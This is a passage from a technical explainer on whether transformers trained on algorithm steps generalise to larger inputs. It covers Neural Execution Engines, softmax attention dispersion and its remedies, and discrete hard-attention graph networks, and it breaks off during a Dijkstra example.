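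Two special symbols have their own vectors. One marks the start of a sequence and also stands for zero. The other, e, marks the end of a list and also stands for infinity, so the network learns that e is larger than any number and that adding a number to e gives e. Shortest-path algorithms need infinity for nodes they have not reached yet. The 2019 graph networks used a large finite number instead.

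### A value, a pointer and a new mask

An NEE performs one step of an algorithm each time the program calls it. For selection sort, a call works as follows:

1. The encoder reads the list together with a mask and ignores every number whose mask value is 1.
2. The decoder attends to the encoded numbers and outputs the smallest one as eight binary digits. Its own input is the same fixed vector at every call.
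3. The attention weights in the decoder's last layer serve as the pointer. At test time, the position with the highest weight becomes 1 and all others become 0.
4. A small convolutional network combines the old mask with the pointer to produce the mask for the next call.

With b for the old mask, p for the pointer and ∥ for placing the two side by side, the mask update is:

$$\hat{b} = \sigma\big(F(C(N(b \,\|\, p)))\big)$$

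N normalises the values. C is a convolution with 16 filters, each covering three neighbouring positions. F is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

The convolution uses the same filters at every position, so a rule it learns on eight positions also applies to the hundredth. The researchers also tried updating the mask with a transformer that used numbered positions, but it often failed at positions absent from training. For sorting, the main network has no position information, because including it made performance worse.

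On the earlier list 5, 2, 8, 3, the first call selects the 2, and the convolution turns the mask 0 0 0 0 and the pointer 0 1 0 0 into the mask 0 1 0 0. The second call selects the 3, and the pointer 0 0 0 1 changes the mask to 0 1 0 1. The convolution only has to learn to set a position's new mask value to 1 if either the old mask or the pointer is 1 there, and to 0 otherwise.

Merge sort needs a different rule. It splits a list into single numbers, then repeatedly merges pairs of sorted lists, comparing the first unused number of each and taking the smaller. Yan and colleagues join the two lists into one input, with an e after each list, and leave only one number from each list unmasked. The table below shows the merge of the lists 2, 7 and 3, 5.

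| Call | Mask over 2, 7, e, 3, 5, e | Compared | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 7 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 7 and 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 | 7 and e | 7 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 | e and e | stop |

After each call, the convolution masks the selected position and unmasks the one to its right:

$$b_j^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_j = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } p_{j-1} = 1 \\ b_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

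A filter that covers three positions can see everything this rule depends on, however long the lists are.

### Learned operations in a written program

Yan and colleagues wrote each algorithm as an ordinary program and replaced certain operations in it with trained networks, so the networks did not learn the whole algorithm.

| Algorithm | Learned | Written into the program |
|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | Finding the minimum and its position; updating the mask | The loop; adding each number to the output |
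| Merge sort | Choosing the smaller number; updating the mask | Splitting the list; the order of the merges |
| Dijkstra | Addition; taking the smaller of two distances; choosing the next node | The loop; looking up edges; storing distances |
| Prim | Taking the smaller of two edge weights; choosing the next node | The loop; looking up edges; storing the tree |

Dijkstra's algorithm shows how the parts work together. In the five-node graph from the earlier sections, the edge lengths, multiplied by ten to make them whole numbers, are A–B 9, A–C 4, B–D 3, C–D 6 and D–E 5. Starting from A, the program looks up A's edges, and a network trained on addition computes 0 + 9 for B and 0 + 4 for C. Another call compares these sums with the stored distances, which are still infinite, and keeps the smaller values. A network trained to find minimums then selects C, the nearest unprocessed node, and the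 mask removes C from later choices. In the next round, the addition network computes 4 + 6 = 10 for D, and the minimum network selects B at distance 9. The route to D through B would have length 12, so D keeps its distance of 10, and E's distance is 10 + 5 = 15.

Yan and colleagues trained the minimum network on sorting and reused it for the graph algorithms without retraining. In their published code, the example commands for this setting load the same saved network for Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms.

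The recursive networks of Cai, Shin and Song learned which operation to call next, but the operations themselves, such as swapping two numbers, were built in. An NEE instead learns the operations and follows a built-in sequence of calls, so neither experiment shows a network learning both parts.

Each NEE call also passes only numbers, pointers and masks to the next, not hidden vectors. The network therefore has no continuous memory that could drift over a long run, as a graph network's memory can. Later graph networks also avoid continuous memory by making the state of every node and edge discrete.

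### Results from 25 to 100 items

Yan and colleagues trained on 20,000 lists or graphs with at most eight items. The first graph tests used Erdős–Rényi graphs, and a second set mixed these with three other families: rings with added shortcuts, graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours, and graphs with highly connected hubs. They tested 100 graphs at each size.

| Task | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
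|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merge sort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dijkstra, Erdős–Rényi graphs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prim, Erdős–Rényi graphs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dijkstra, four families, trained on sorting and addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prim, four families, trained on sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dijkstra, four families, trained on its own steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.91% |
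| Prim, four families, trained on its own steps | 100% | 99% | 93% | 92% |

Accuracy on Dijkstra's algorithm was slightly below 100% at two sizes between those in the table: 99.99% on graphs of 92 nodes and 99.98% on graphs of 97. Accuracy here is the share of distances that are correct, so the model got one distance wrong in about 9,200 and two in about 9,700.

The measure for Prim's algorithm is stricter, because a graph counts as correct only if its whole tree is. The graph networks of 2019 chose the right next node only 41% of the time at 100 nodes. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yan and colleagues pointed out that the two experiments differed in their data, training details and number encoding, so the better score does not show which difference was responsible. Another difference is that the written program kept track of the tree and looked up the edges, which the graph networks had to do themselves.

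The last two rows of the table show that, unexpectedly, the network ran Prim's algorithm less accurately when trained on the algorithm's own steps than when trained on sorting. After training on Prim's steps, it got eight of the 100 largest trees wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the data between training and test graphs. Part of the shift probably arises because the lightest edges to the tree have smaller and more similar weights in larger graphs, so traces from eight-node graphs contain few of the long lists of close values that occur in 100-node graphs. Sorting data can cover the range of values more evenly, since the researchers choose the numbers directly.

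### Adding numbers that never occurred in training

The addition network was correct on all new pairs of numbers when every number from 0 to 255 had appeared in training. The researchers then removed randomly chosen numbers from the training data altogether.

| Numbers in training | 256 | 128 | 89 | 76 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.00% | 96.53% |

When trained on only a quarter of the numbers, the network still added correctly more than 96% of the time. A separate network for multiplication, trained on 12-bit numbers, reached 100%, but with no numbers held out of training.

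Binary embeddings make this possible because a network that never sees 9 in training still learns v₀ and v₃, the vectors that make up its embedding, from other numbers. Yan and colleagues also plotted the embeddings and found that the held-out numbers lay where they logically belonged among the others. Some of this regularity follows from the formula, since any two numbers that differ only in their last binary digit must be separated by v₀. The addition scores are better evidence because they also depend on how the rest of the network uses the vectors.

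The held-out numbers were scattered across the range, so every binary digit still occurred in training. A reviewer asked Yan and colleagues what would happen if training covered only 0 to 63 and the tests used larger numbers. They agreed that the network would fail, because it would have no trained vectors for the two highest digits. The NEE can therefore handle more items than it was trained on, but not larger numbers. The Neural GPU, trained on binary addition in 2015, did generalise to numbers with many more digits.

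The 8-bit limit also affects the longer tests. A list of more than 256 numbers must contain repeats, and 8 bits can't represent a route length above 255. The researchers chose edge weights to keep distances within this range, which becomes harder as graphs grow and routes get longer.

The perfect scores come from a single evaluation run on inputs of at most 100 items. A sample of 100 correct trees is good evidence of a low failure rate, but a network that failed on 3% of such graphs would still get all 100 right about one time in twenty. The graphs were all synthetic. Tests at 1,000 items would have been more informative, since even small error rates per step add up over a run that long.

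### Why did attention stay sharp?

Masking reduces the number of items the network can attend to, which can explain how it handles longer lists in merge sort but not in selection sort. Merge sort leaves only two positions unmasked at any time, however long the lists are. On the first step of a 100-item selection sort, nothing is masked, so the network has to choose among all 100 numbers. In 92 of the 100 steps, more than eight numbers remain unmasked, which is more than any training list contained.

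Yan and colleagues argue that the mask helps by leaving the rest of the network with one task instead of two. The ordinary transformer has to work out from its partial output which numbers it has already used, and at the same time find the smallest of the others. In the NEE, the mask handles the first task, so the network can learn much larger differences between the attention scores, which produce sharper weights.

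Suppose the right item has a score that is Δ higher than those of the other n − 1 items, which all have equal scores. Its softmax weight at temperature 1 is:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

| Score difference Δ | 8 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.955 | 0.600 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.996 | 0.957 |

A score difference of 5 is enough for eight items but not for 100. A difference of 10 gives the same weight at 1,000 items as a difference of 5 gives at eight. Larger differences therefore only postpone the blurring, and a later theorem shows that softmax attention with bounded scores must spread out as lists grow. The NEE is not guaranteed to be accurate on lists of every length.

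The ordinary transformer's attention map supports this account better than an explanation based on the number of items alone. The input list stays the same length throughout sorting, while the number of unused items falls. Attention was sharpest in the first steps, but it would have been blurriest there if the number of candidates caused the blurring. The partial output grows with each step, and attention began to blur when it reached about eight numbers, the maximum in training. The NEE's decoder doesn't read a partial output, so each call resembles the first step on a somewhat shorter list. The evidence for larger score differences is less direct. The NEE's attention map remains sharp on long lists, but this could have other causes.

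Taking the position with the highest weight, the argmax, also protects the run from small errors. If the right item has a weight of 0.6 and the other 99 share the rest, the argmax still selects the right item, and the convolution receives a pointer with a single 1, like those in training. If the convolution received the raw weights instead, it might partly mask many positions, and these errors could accumulate over successive calls.

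The sorting network has to make a hard choice when a list contains equal numbers. Two copies of 4, for example, have the same embedding and no position information, so they get the same attention score. Neither can receive more than half the weight, however far their score is above the others. The argmax picks one copy and the convolution masks it, leaving the other available for the next call. If the numbers in a list of 100 are drawn independently from 256 possible values, the list will almost certainly contain repeats.

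The argmax cannot explain the whole result, however, because it is applied only to the pointer. The value added to the sorted list still depends on a weighted average, so blurred attention can make it wrong even when the pointer is right. Since the outputs were correct at 100 items, the attention weights must have been sharp enough for the decoder to recover the right digits. Yan and colleagues do not report results without the argmax, so how much it contributed is unknown.

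### Did supervising the mask help or hurt?

NEE training supplies the correct mask at each step, but Yan and colleagues report an ablation in an appendix where this extra supervision made generalisation worse, because the model could overfit to the mask during training.

This ablation most likely concerns the ordinary transformer. The appendix includes it, with the five changes described above, in a series of tests on "the transformer model", and the caption of its graph refers to transformers rather than NEEs. The exchange with the reviewers also supports this reading. A reviewer asked whether the ordinary transformer had received the correct masks in training, since otherwise the NEE might owe its success to more detailed supervision. Yan and colleagues replied that both models had the correct values and masks during training and that neither had the correct masks at test time. They added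 that an ordinary transformer without any masks also performed poorly, and promised an ablation on this for the next version. They posted a revised version in October 2020.

On this reading, "overfitting" means that the transformer came to rely on correct masks that were missing at test time. Teacher forcing can cause the same problem. The NEE has a component that produces the next mask, so it can supply the missing masks itself.

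It is unclear from the description whether the ordinary transformer ran without a mask at test time or had to produce one itself. If it ran without one, its accuracy should have fallen on lists of eight numbers too, but the improved version got 99% right at that length. The public code does not resolve this, because Yan and colleagues' repository contains only the NEE and refers users to a general TensorFlow tutorial for the baseline.

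The experiments cover three of the four possible combinations:

| | Without correct masks in training | With correct masks in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Fails on long lists | Fails on long lists |
| NEE | Not reported | 100% up to 100 items |

The right-hand column suggests that supervising the mask is not sufficient and that the NEE's design is essential, although the two models also differ in the decoder's input and in whether they use a pointer. The missing combination would show whether the NEE needs the correct masks. Supervising the masks did improve results in the pointer graph networks of the same year, but those masks served a different task, marking the nodes whose pointers should change.

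### The reviewers' objection

One reviewer of Yan and colleagues' paper considered the dependence on such strong supervision a fundamental problem. Producing the training data requires already having the algorithm, which could simply be run instead. A network that learned from examples alone could be useful for problems with no known algorithm, but the NEE at best reproduces a known one. After reading the researchers' reply, the reviewer added that success should not be surprising, since an algorithm generalises perfectly and the network only has to imitate it.

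A second reviewer saw limited novelty, because the recursive networks of Cai, Shin and Song had already generalised perfectly from execution traces and later work had reduced the supervision they needed. This reviewer also thought the learned subroutines were the main contribution, since the program that combined them was supplied. The summary of the reviews of Yan and colleagues' paper describes opinions as borderline and the domain as fairly narrow. It also notes that the main experiments lack a direct comparison with an ordinary transformer, although the earlier sorting experiment shows the ordinary transformer's weakness.

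In their reply, the researchers described the work as a form of imitation learning. They wanted to find out whether a transformer could generalise in this way at all and by what mechanism, and they left weaker supervision to later work. They also emphasised that ordinary transformers fail on these tasks even with strong supervision. In the paper, Yan and colleagues also give practical reasons for imitating subroutines, namely that programmers divide problems in a similar way and that intermediate results show where a network goes wrong.

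The first reviewer is right that the NEE has little use for sorting numbers or finding shortest paths, but the claim that its success was to be expected is harder to defend. Training a network on a correct algorithm does not ensure that it will execute the algorithm correctly on larger inputs. The ordinary transformer was trained on the same algorithm, with the same intermediate results, and got fewer than one number in ten right at length 100. The graph networks of 2019 were also trained on every step and still lost accuracy on larger graphs.

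## Why does attention blur as inputs grow?

Dispersion, the thinning of softmax weights as items are added, probably only partly explains why attention blurred in the sorting experiments. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that, under common conditions, dispersion always occurs once there are enough items. This matters for what they call sharp functions, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs however long the list is. The maximum of a list is sharp because it equals a single item, while the average is not because it depends on every item.

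### The dispersion lemma

Suppose an attention head scores n items, and every score lies between two fixed numbers, m and M. The difference δ = M − m is called the spread. In the softmax formula, the numerator for any item is at most exp(M/τ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/τ). Dividing one by the other gives an upper limit on the weight, and exchanging m and M gives a lower limit:

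$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\tau} \;\le\; a_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\tau}$$

The spread and the temperature τ do not change with n, so both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n. Every weight, including the best item's, therefore shrinks at the same rate.

If the best item's score is 5.7 higher than all the others and τ = 1, its weight is 0.98 among 8 items, 0.75 among 100 and 0.23 among 1,000. At 1,000 items, more than three quarters of the message comes from items that the head should ignore. Solving the weight formula for the lead Δ that the best item needs to reach a weight w gives:

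$$\Delta = \tau \ln\!\Big(\frac{(n-1)\,w}{1-w}\Big)$$

For a weight of 0.9, the lead must be 4.1 among 8 items, 6.8 among 100 and 9.1 among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so the lead must grow with log n.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, tested this rule on an attention layer with hand-set scores, so training errors played no part. The task came from the card game SET, where three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour, is the same on all three or different on all three. The layer had to decide whether any two cards on the table completed a set with a card in hand, so it compared pairs. A table of 8 cards has 28 pairs, and a table of 48 has 1,128. With a temperature tuned for 8 cards, the layer made errors from 48 cards onwards. When the scores were multiplied by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the number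 of pairs, it answered every test deal correctly up to 364 cards, the largest table tested.

### From one head to a whole transformer

The lemma assumes that scores stay within a fixed range. Veličković and colleagues then proved that this holds in transformers under four assumptions:

- The input items come from a finite vocabulary.
- The network consists only of continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention.
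- Each head attends to the whole input.
- The temperature is fixed and above zero.

The embeddings of a finite vocabulary lie in a bounded region, and a continuous feedforward layer maps any closed, bounded region to another. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which always lies in their convex hull. The attention scores therefore stay bounded through any fixed number of layers, however long the input is. By the lemma, every attention weight then falls below any chosen threshold ε once n exceeds exp(δ/τ)/ε.

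The proof that this causes errors uses a list with one high value and n − 1 copies of a lower value. As the weight on the high value approaches zero, the head's output approaches its output for a list with only the lower value. At finite precision, the two outputs eventually become identical, so the network gets the maximum of at least one of the lists wrong.

The proof needs such a lopsided list because small individual weights are not always harmful. In random lists drawn from 256 numbers, the highest number makes up about 1/256 of the items at any length. As the list grows, each copy of that number gets less weight, but there are more copies, so their combined weight stays about the same. The theorem guarantees errors on some long inputs, but those inputs may be rare in practice.

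The input length at which attention starts to blur depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two of Google's Gemma language models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 5.82 and ranged from 0.09 to 32.74.

An item's lead cannot exceed the spread, so a head with a spread of 5.69 can give a single token at most 7% of its weight among 4,000 tokens. For the same number of tokens, a spread of 14.78 raises the limit above 99.8%. At a spread of 32.74, the limit stays above one half until the input reaches about 10¹⁴ tokens. Dispersion therefore constrains a typical head at ordinary lengths, but not the sharpest heads. Some heads may have a small spread because their function is to average.

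Several designs fall outside the theorem. Sigmoid attention does not force the weights to add up to 1, and hard attention ignores everything except the highest-scoring item. Local attention limits the number of items, for example when each node in a graph attends only to a fixed number of neighbours. Feedforward layers with sudden jumps break the continuity assumption. Soft attention can also imitate hard attention through rounding, some forms of layer normalisation, or position embeddings that grow without limit (*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, 2024).

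Depth can make dispersion worse. A head with nearly equal weights outputs roughly the average of all items. If every head in a layer attends to all items this way, and no connections carry the original input past the layer, all positions receive the same vector, and later heads have no differences left to score. Most transformers have such connections, so blurring in one layer does not necessarily spread to the next.

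### Finding the largest of 16,384 items

Veličković and colleagues tested dispersion on a task called max retrieval. Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must predict the class of the item with the highest priority. The network had a single attention head, with small feedforward networks before and after it. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items. The priorities are bounded, so the scores are bounded too and the lemma applies, even though the priorities do not come from a finite vocabulary.

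The researchers also tried a remedy called adaptive temperature, which lowers the temperature when attention is spread out. It measures the spreading by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one item has all the weight and ln n if all n items share it equally. To find a suitable temperature for each entropy, the researchers collected examples in which the right item did not have the highest score. For each one, they searched for the temperature that gave the right item the most weight, then fitted a curve to the results. The method computes the attention weights once, reads a new temperature off the curve if the entropy is above 0.5, and computes the weights again. It never raises the temperature above 1.

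The table gives accuracy averaged over ten training runs. Guessing would score 10%.

| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 70.1% | 53.8% | 35.7% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 72.5% | 57.7% | 39.4% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The gain peaks at 3.9 points at 1,024 items. It is probably this small partly because the fitted curve never multiplies the scores by much more than 2.4. At an entropy of about 6, equivalent to equal attention on about 400 items, the curve gives a temperature above 1, so the method makes no correction.

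Adaptive temperature was more useful when the network trained with it. On a text version of the thirty CLRS algorithms, the smaller Gemma model did better on nearly all of them when fine-tuned with adaptive temperature than without it. Adding it only at test time did not work well in this setting. Numbers in the text often span several tokens, so a head may need to attend to more than one.

### Why a temperature of zero can fail

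At a temperature of zero, softmax becomes hard attention and cannot disperse. However, lowering a trained network's temperature to zero only works if the right item has the highest score. Suppose a wrong item scores 5.0 and the right one 4.9. At a temperature of one, they receive weights of 0.52 and 0.48, so the next layer still gets nearly half of the right item's content, whereas at a temperature of zero it gets none.

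Veličković and colleagues argue that training makes such mistakes more likely. They prove that the spread of the scores has an upper limit, which depends on the length of the input vectors and how much the query and key matrices can stretch them. A head can therefore become sharp only if its weights are large enough or its input vectors are long enough. Large weights encourage overfitting, which can make the head rank the wrong item first on unfamiliar inputs.

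Mohsenvand found a scoring error in 20 softmax networks trained on max retrieval. Within each class, an item's score rose with its priority, but each class also had its own small offset, equivalent to 0.002 to 0.006 in priority. In a set of 16 items, the top two priorities differ by 0.059 on average, so the offsets rarely change which item scores highest. In a set of 4,096, the average difference is only 0.00024, so an item from a class with a higher offset often scores above the true maximum.

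At a temperature of zero, which removes dispersion, these networks named the correct class for only 36.3% of the sets with 4,096 items. That is better than the 22.6% in the table above, although the two figures come from different training runs. Most of the answers were still wrong because the networks ranked the items incorrectly. Mohsenvand could predict each network's score from its offsets to within half a percentage point.

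The ranking was much better in six layers that Mohsenvand trained on SET with 8-card tables. At 364 cards, they scored 72.0% with their normal temperature and 99.8% at a temperature of zero, with no retraining. Multiplying the attention scores by 2, 4 and 8 instead gave 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. Mohsenvand also trained networks at zero temperature from the start, and these did far better on max retrieval, as a later section describes.

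### Scaling scores with log n

If the required lead grows with log n, a network can multiply its scores by log n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies them by c log n, where each head learns its own constant c. If the best item leads all the others by Δ, its weight becomes:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-c\Delta}}$$

When Δ is larger than 1/c, this weight approaches 1 as n grows. With c = 0.43 and Δ = 5, it rises from 0.93 with 8 items to 0.9996 with 1,000. Under ordinary softmax, the weight falls from 0.95 to 0.13. When all the scores lie within 1/c of each other, attention still spreads out, which suits a head that needs to average. The lemma does not apply because the scaling is equivalent to a temperature that falls towards zero as n grows.

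Nakanishi found the logarithm by experiment, having a language model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with the scaling could find a fact in texts about ten times longer than those in training. Adding the scaling only after training helped less, but switching to it for the last eighth of training gave most of the benefit. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a fixed multiplier of 1.5 improved retrieval from long texts, and one that grows logarithmically improved it further.

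However, log n is the right factor only if the lead stays the same as items are added. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, proved that the right factor depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. The factor must grow faster if competitors crowd closer to the top score as the input grows, and can grow more slowly if few are close. In the language model Qwen-7B, on texts longer than those it was trained on, the best factor grew roughly as the square of log n or slightly faster. When Hayase and Karakida repeated Nakanishi's experiment with a small GPT model, the learned multipliers grew roughly as the square root of log n.

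Max retrieval is an extreme case of crowding. Suppose the priorities are evenly spaced over a fixed range and the score is a fixed multiple of the priority. A multiple that gives the highest-priority item a weight of 0.95 among 16 items gives it only 0.38 among 100 and 0.05 among 1,000. The multiple would have to grow in proportion to n to keep the weight constant, so scaling it with log n can delay failure on this task but not prevent it.

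### Attention weights of exactly zero

Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can give an item no weight at all. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used a family of functions called α-entmax:

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha-1)\,s_i - \lambda\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The bracket turns negative numbers into zero, and λ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. With α = 2, the scores 2, 1.5, 0.2 and 0 give a threshold of 1.25 and weights of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Adding a thousand more items with a score of 0.2 would not change these weights, because the new items all fall below the threshold.

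Sparse attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring item if its score leads every other by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for α = 2 and 2 for α = 1.5. This threshold does not depend on n. But attention can still spread out when many items score within that threshold of the highest.

Vasylenko and colleagues also combined sparse attention with scaling, where each head learns to multiply its scores by a factor that depends on the content and on a power γ of log n. The table compares the remedies on max retrieval, again after training on at most 16 items.

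| Attention | 16 items | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% |
| Softmax, temperature fixed at 0.0004 | 99.2% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| Scores scaled with log n | 99.4% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 44.7% |
| Softmax over the two highest scores | 99.4% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 48.3% |
| Sparse, α = 1.5 | 99.4% | 89.9% | 65.1% | 36.8% |
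| Sparse, α = 16 | 99.6% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
| Sparse, α = 64 | 99.1% | 88.7% | 64.6% | 28.1% |
| Sparse with learned scaling, γ = 3 | 99.6% | 96.0% | 85.9% | 62.7% |

The first two rows are averages from the original experiment, while the others show the best of several runs. This favours the newer methods, but probably not by much, since the standard softmax network that Vasylenko and colleagues trained themselves scored 24.1% at 4,096 items. The settings matter more. With γ = 4 instead of 3, the last method's score drops to 45.9%. A very high α also hurts performance, because it makes attention so hard that there is almost no gradient to train on.

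Sparse attention with learned scaling, trained on a recall task with sequences of up to 64 tokens, answered 95.3% of sequences of about 65,000 tokens correctly. Scaling with log n alone reached 26.7%, and softmax reached 3.0%. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) also found that α-entmax functions extrapolated better on recall, sorting and reversing than attention that weighted a fixed number of top items equally.

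Sparsity can also remove items that the network needs. In one text-copying comparison by Vasylenko and colleagues, sparse attention without scaling reproduced 14.6% of 512-token sequences, while softmax reproduced 98.8%. Learned scaling largely fixed this by spreading attention more widely. On sorting, every method failed completely at eight times the training length, so sharp attention is not enough for every task. *TabICLv2* (2026) points out that replacements for softmax also need specialised code, whereas log n scaling works with existing fast implementations.

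### The shrinking variance of attention outputs

Dispersion also narrows the range of values that the next layer receives. If n items have nearly equal weights, the output is close to the average of their values. The standard deviation of an average of n independent values falls as 1/√n, so it is 16 times smaller at 4,096 items than at 16. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, proved that the variance of each output component tends to zero as n grows if the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary and their values average to zero.

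They then measured the first layer of the language model Llama-3.2-1B. With random tokens and no position information, the standard deviation fell roughly as the theory predicts. It also fell clearly with ordinary sentences, whose words are not independent. The layers after the attention head were trained on outputs that varied more, so the outputs from long inputs differ from their training data.

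As a partial remedy, Li and colleagues applied layer normalisation directly after attention. This gives each output vector a standard mean and variance, then applies a learned rescaling. The table shows accuracy at 4,096 items, averaged over 100 training runs on inputs of at most 16 items. In dictionary lookup, the network finds the value stored under a given key.

| Network | Max retrieval | Dictionary lookup |
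|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 44.2% | 38.7% |
| With layer normalisation | 49.2% | 44.1% |
| With adaptive temperature | 54.2% | 38.6% |
| With both | 58.9% | 44.5% |

Normalisation helps on both tasks, but it cannot recover an item that has lost nearly all its attention weight. At 16,384 items, max retrieval with normalisation alone reaches 22.6%. At 4,096 items, the softmax network here scores almost twice as high as the one in the original experiment, although the task and design are nearly the same. Training details can evidently matter more than some of the remedies, so small differences between papers' results mean little.

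### Consequences for supervised attention

An attention target specifies which item should score highest, but not by how much. Suppose a network trains on lists of eight items with a cross-entropy loss on the attention weights. If the right item's score exceeds each of the others by 5.7, the loss is 0.023. A lead of 9.1 would reduce it to 0.0008. Networks with these two leads look almost equally good in training, but on a list of 1,000 items, the smaller lead gives the right item a weight of 0.23 and the larger gives it 0.9.

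Longer training increases the lead, but more and more slowly. The gradient of this loss with respect to the lead is w − 1, so it shrinks to zero as the attention weight w approaches 1. If gradient descent acted on the lead directly, reaching 9.1 would take about 30 times as many steps as reaching 5.7. Common training penalties on large network weights can stop the growth. Training on the right choices at small sizes therefore does not by itself produce the lead that large inputs require.

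Sparse attention can avoid this blur because a finite lead in score is enough to give the right item a weight of exactly 1. The weight stays at 1 for any number of items, as long as no new competitor's score is closer to the right item's than competitors' scores were in training.

A mask reduces n in the formulas to the number of unmasked items. In the merge sort of Yan and colleagues, n is always two, so a lead of 2.2 gives a weight of 0.9 on lists of any length. But the first step of their selection sort on 1,000 numbers still requires a lead of 9.1 for the same weight. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) applies the same principle to large document collections, shortlisting the highest-scoring documents to limit how many tokens enter the softmax. Masks and shortlists both fail if they exclude the item the network needs.

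Hard attention selects one item instead of mixing several, so the right item needs only the highest score, by any margin. Supervising the choice therefore much more closely matches what the network has to do on large inputs. The remaining risk is that the network misranks close competitors, as in max retrieval, and passes on only the wrong item's content.

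## Can a network trained on an algorithm's steps be exact at every size?

Hard attention prevents dispersion, but a network can still drift over a long run if its hidden vectors vary continuously. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova addressed both problems by combining hard attention with a small, fixed set of states for the nodes and edges of a graph. They trained this network on the steps of six algorithms with graphs of at most 16 nodes, and it made no errors on test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. Because the number of states is finite, they could also check every possible transition and prove that the trained network follows its algorithm on graphs of any size. They posted this work in February 2024 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

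### Fixed states and hard attention

The network uses the encode-process-decode design. Its processor is a single attention layer, which works as follows at every step:

1. Each node scores its neighbours and itself. The scores depend on the states of the two nodes and of the edge between them.
2. Hard attention picks the highest score, so the node receives one message and nothing from its other neighbours.
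3. Small feedforward networks compute new vectors for the nodes and edges. A node's new vector depends on its old state, the message and whether the node attended to itself. An edge's new vector depends on its old state, the states of its two ends and whether a message travelled along it in either direction.
4. A discrete bottleneck assigns each new vector to one of a few states. The next step starts from the stored vector for that state.

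Each of the six tasks needs at most five node states and four edge states. In breadth-first search, a node is either discovered or undiscovered, and an edge either holds a pointer or is empty.

The bottleneck stops small errors from building up. If a new vector is slightly off but still falls into the right state, the next step starts from exactly the same vector as it would without the error. A larger error puts the node into a wrong state, and nothing in the design corrects that.

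A few states cannot represent arbitrary edge lengths, so the network keeps such numbers, called scalars, apart from the states. The scalars never enter the messages, and their only role in the attention layer is to rank edges. In the 2024 version, each edge's scalar s is added to its attention score:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\langle Q_j,\, K_i + K_{ij} \rangle}{\sqrt{h}} + s_{ij}$$

Q and K are learned vectors that depend only on the states, and h is the size of the network's vectors. A learned factor can multiply the scalars so that the layer prefers the smallest instead of the largest. The layer is meant to select by state first and use the scalars to break ties. In breadth-first search, an undiscovered node should choose a discovered neighbour over an undiscovered one. If it has several discovered neighbours, it should choose the first in the node order, which the scalars encode.

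Depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and Prim's algorithm make one change to the graph at a time. For these, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova select one edge from the whole graph at each step, so only one message is sent. In the other three tasks, they select a message separately for each node.

Some algorithms also have to change their numbers as they run, and a separate module does this. In the 2024 version, the module is a fixed function with no trainable weights, and the edge states switch it on and off. The revised version has a more general module that can keep a number, add to it or pass it along an edge, depending on the states.

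### One step of Dijkstra's algorithm

The five-node graph from the earlier sections shows how these parts work together. Its edge lengths are A–B 9, A–C 4, B–D 3, C–D 6 and D–E 5. A node is either in the tree of shortest paths or outside it. An edge is empty, holds a pointer, or holds the pointer added at the current step. Each edge also has two scalars, one for each direction, and both start at the edge's length.

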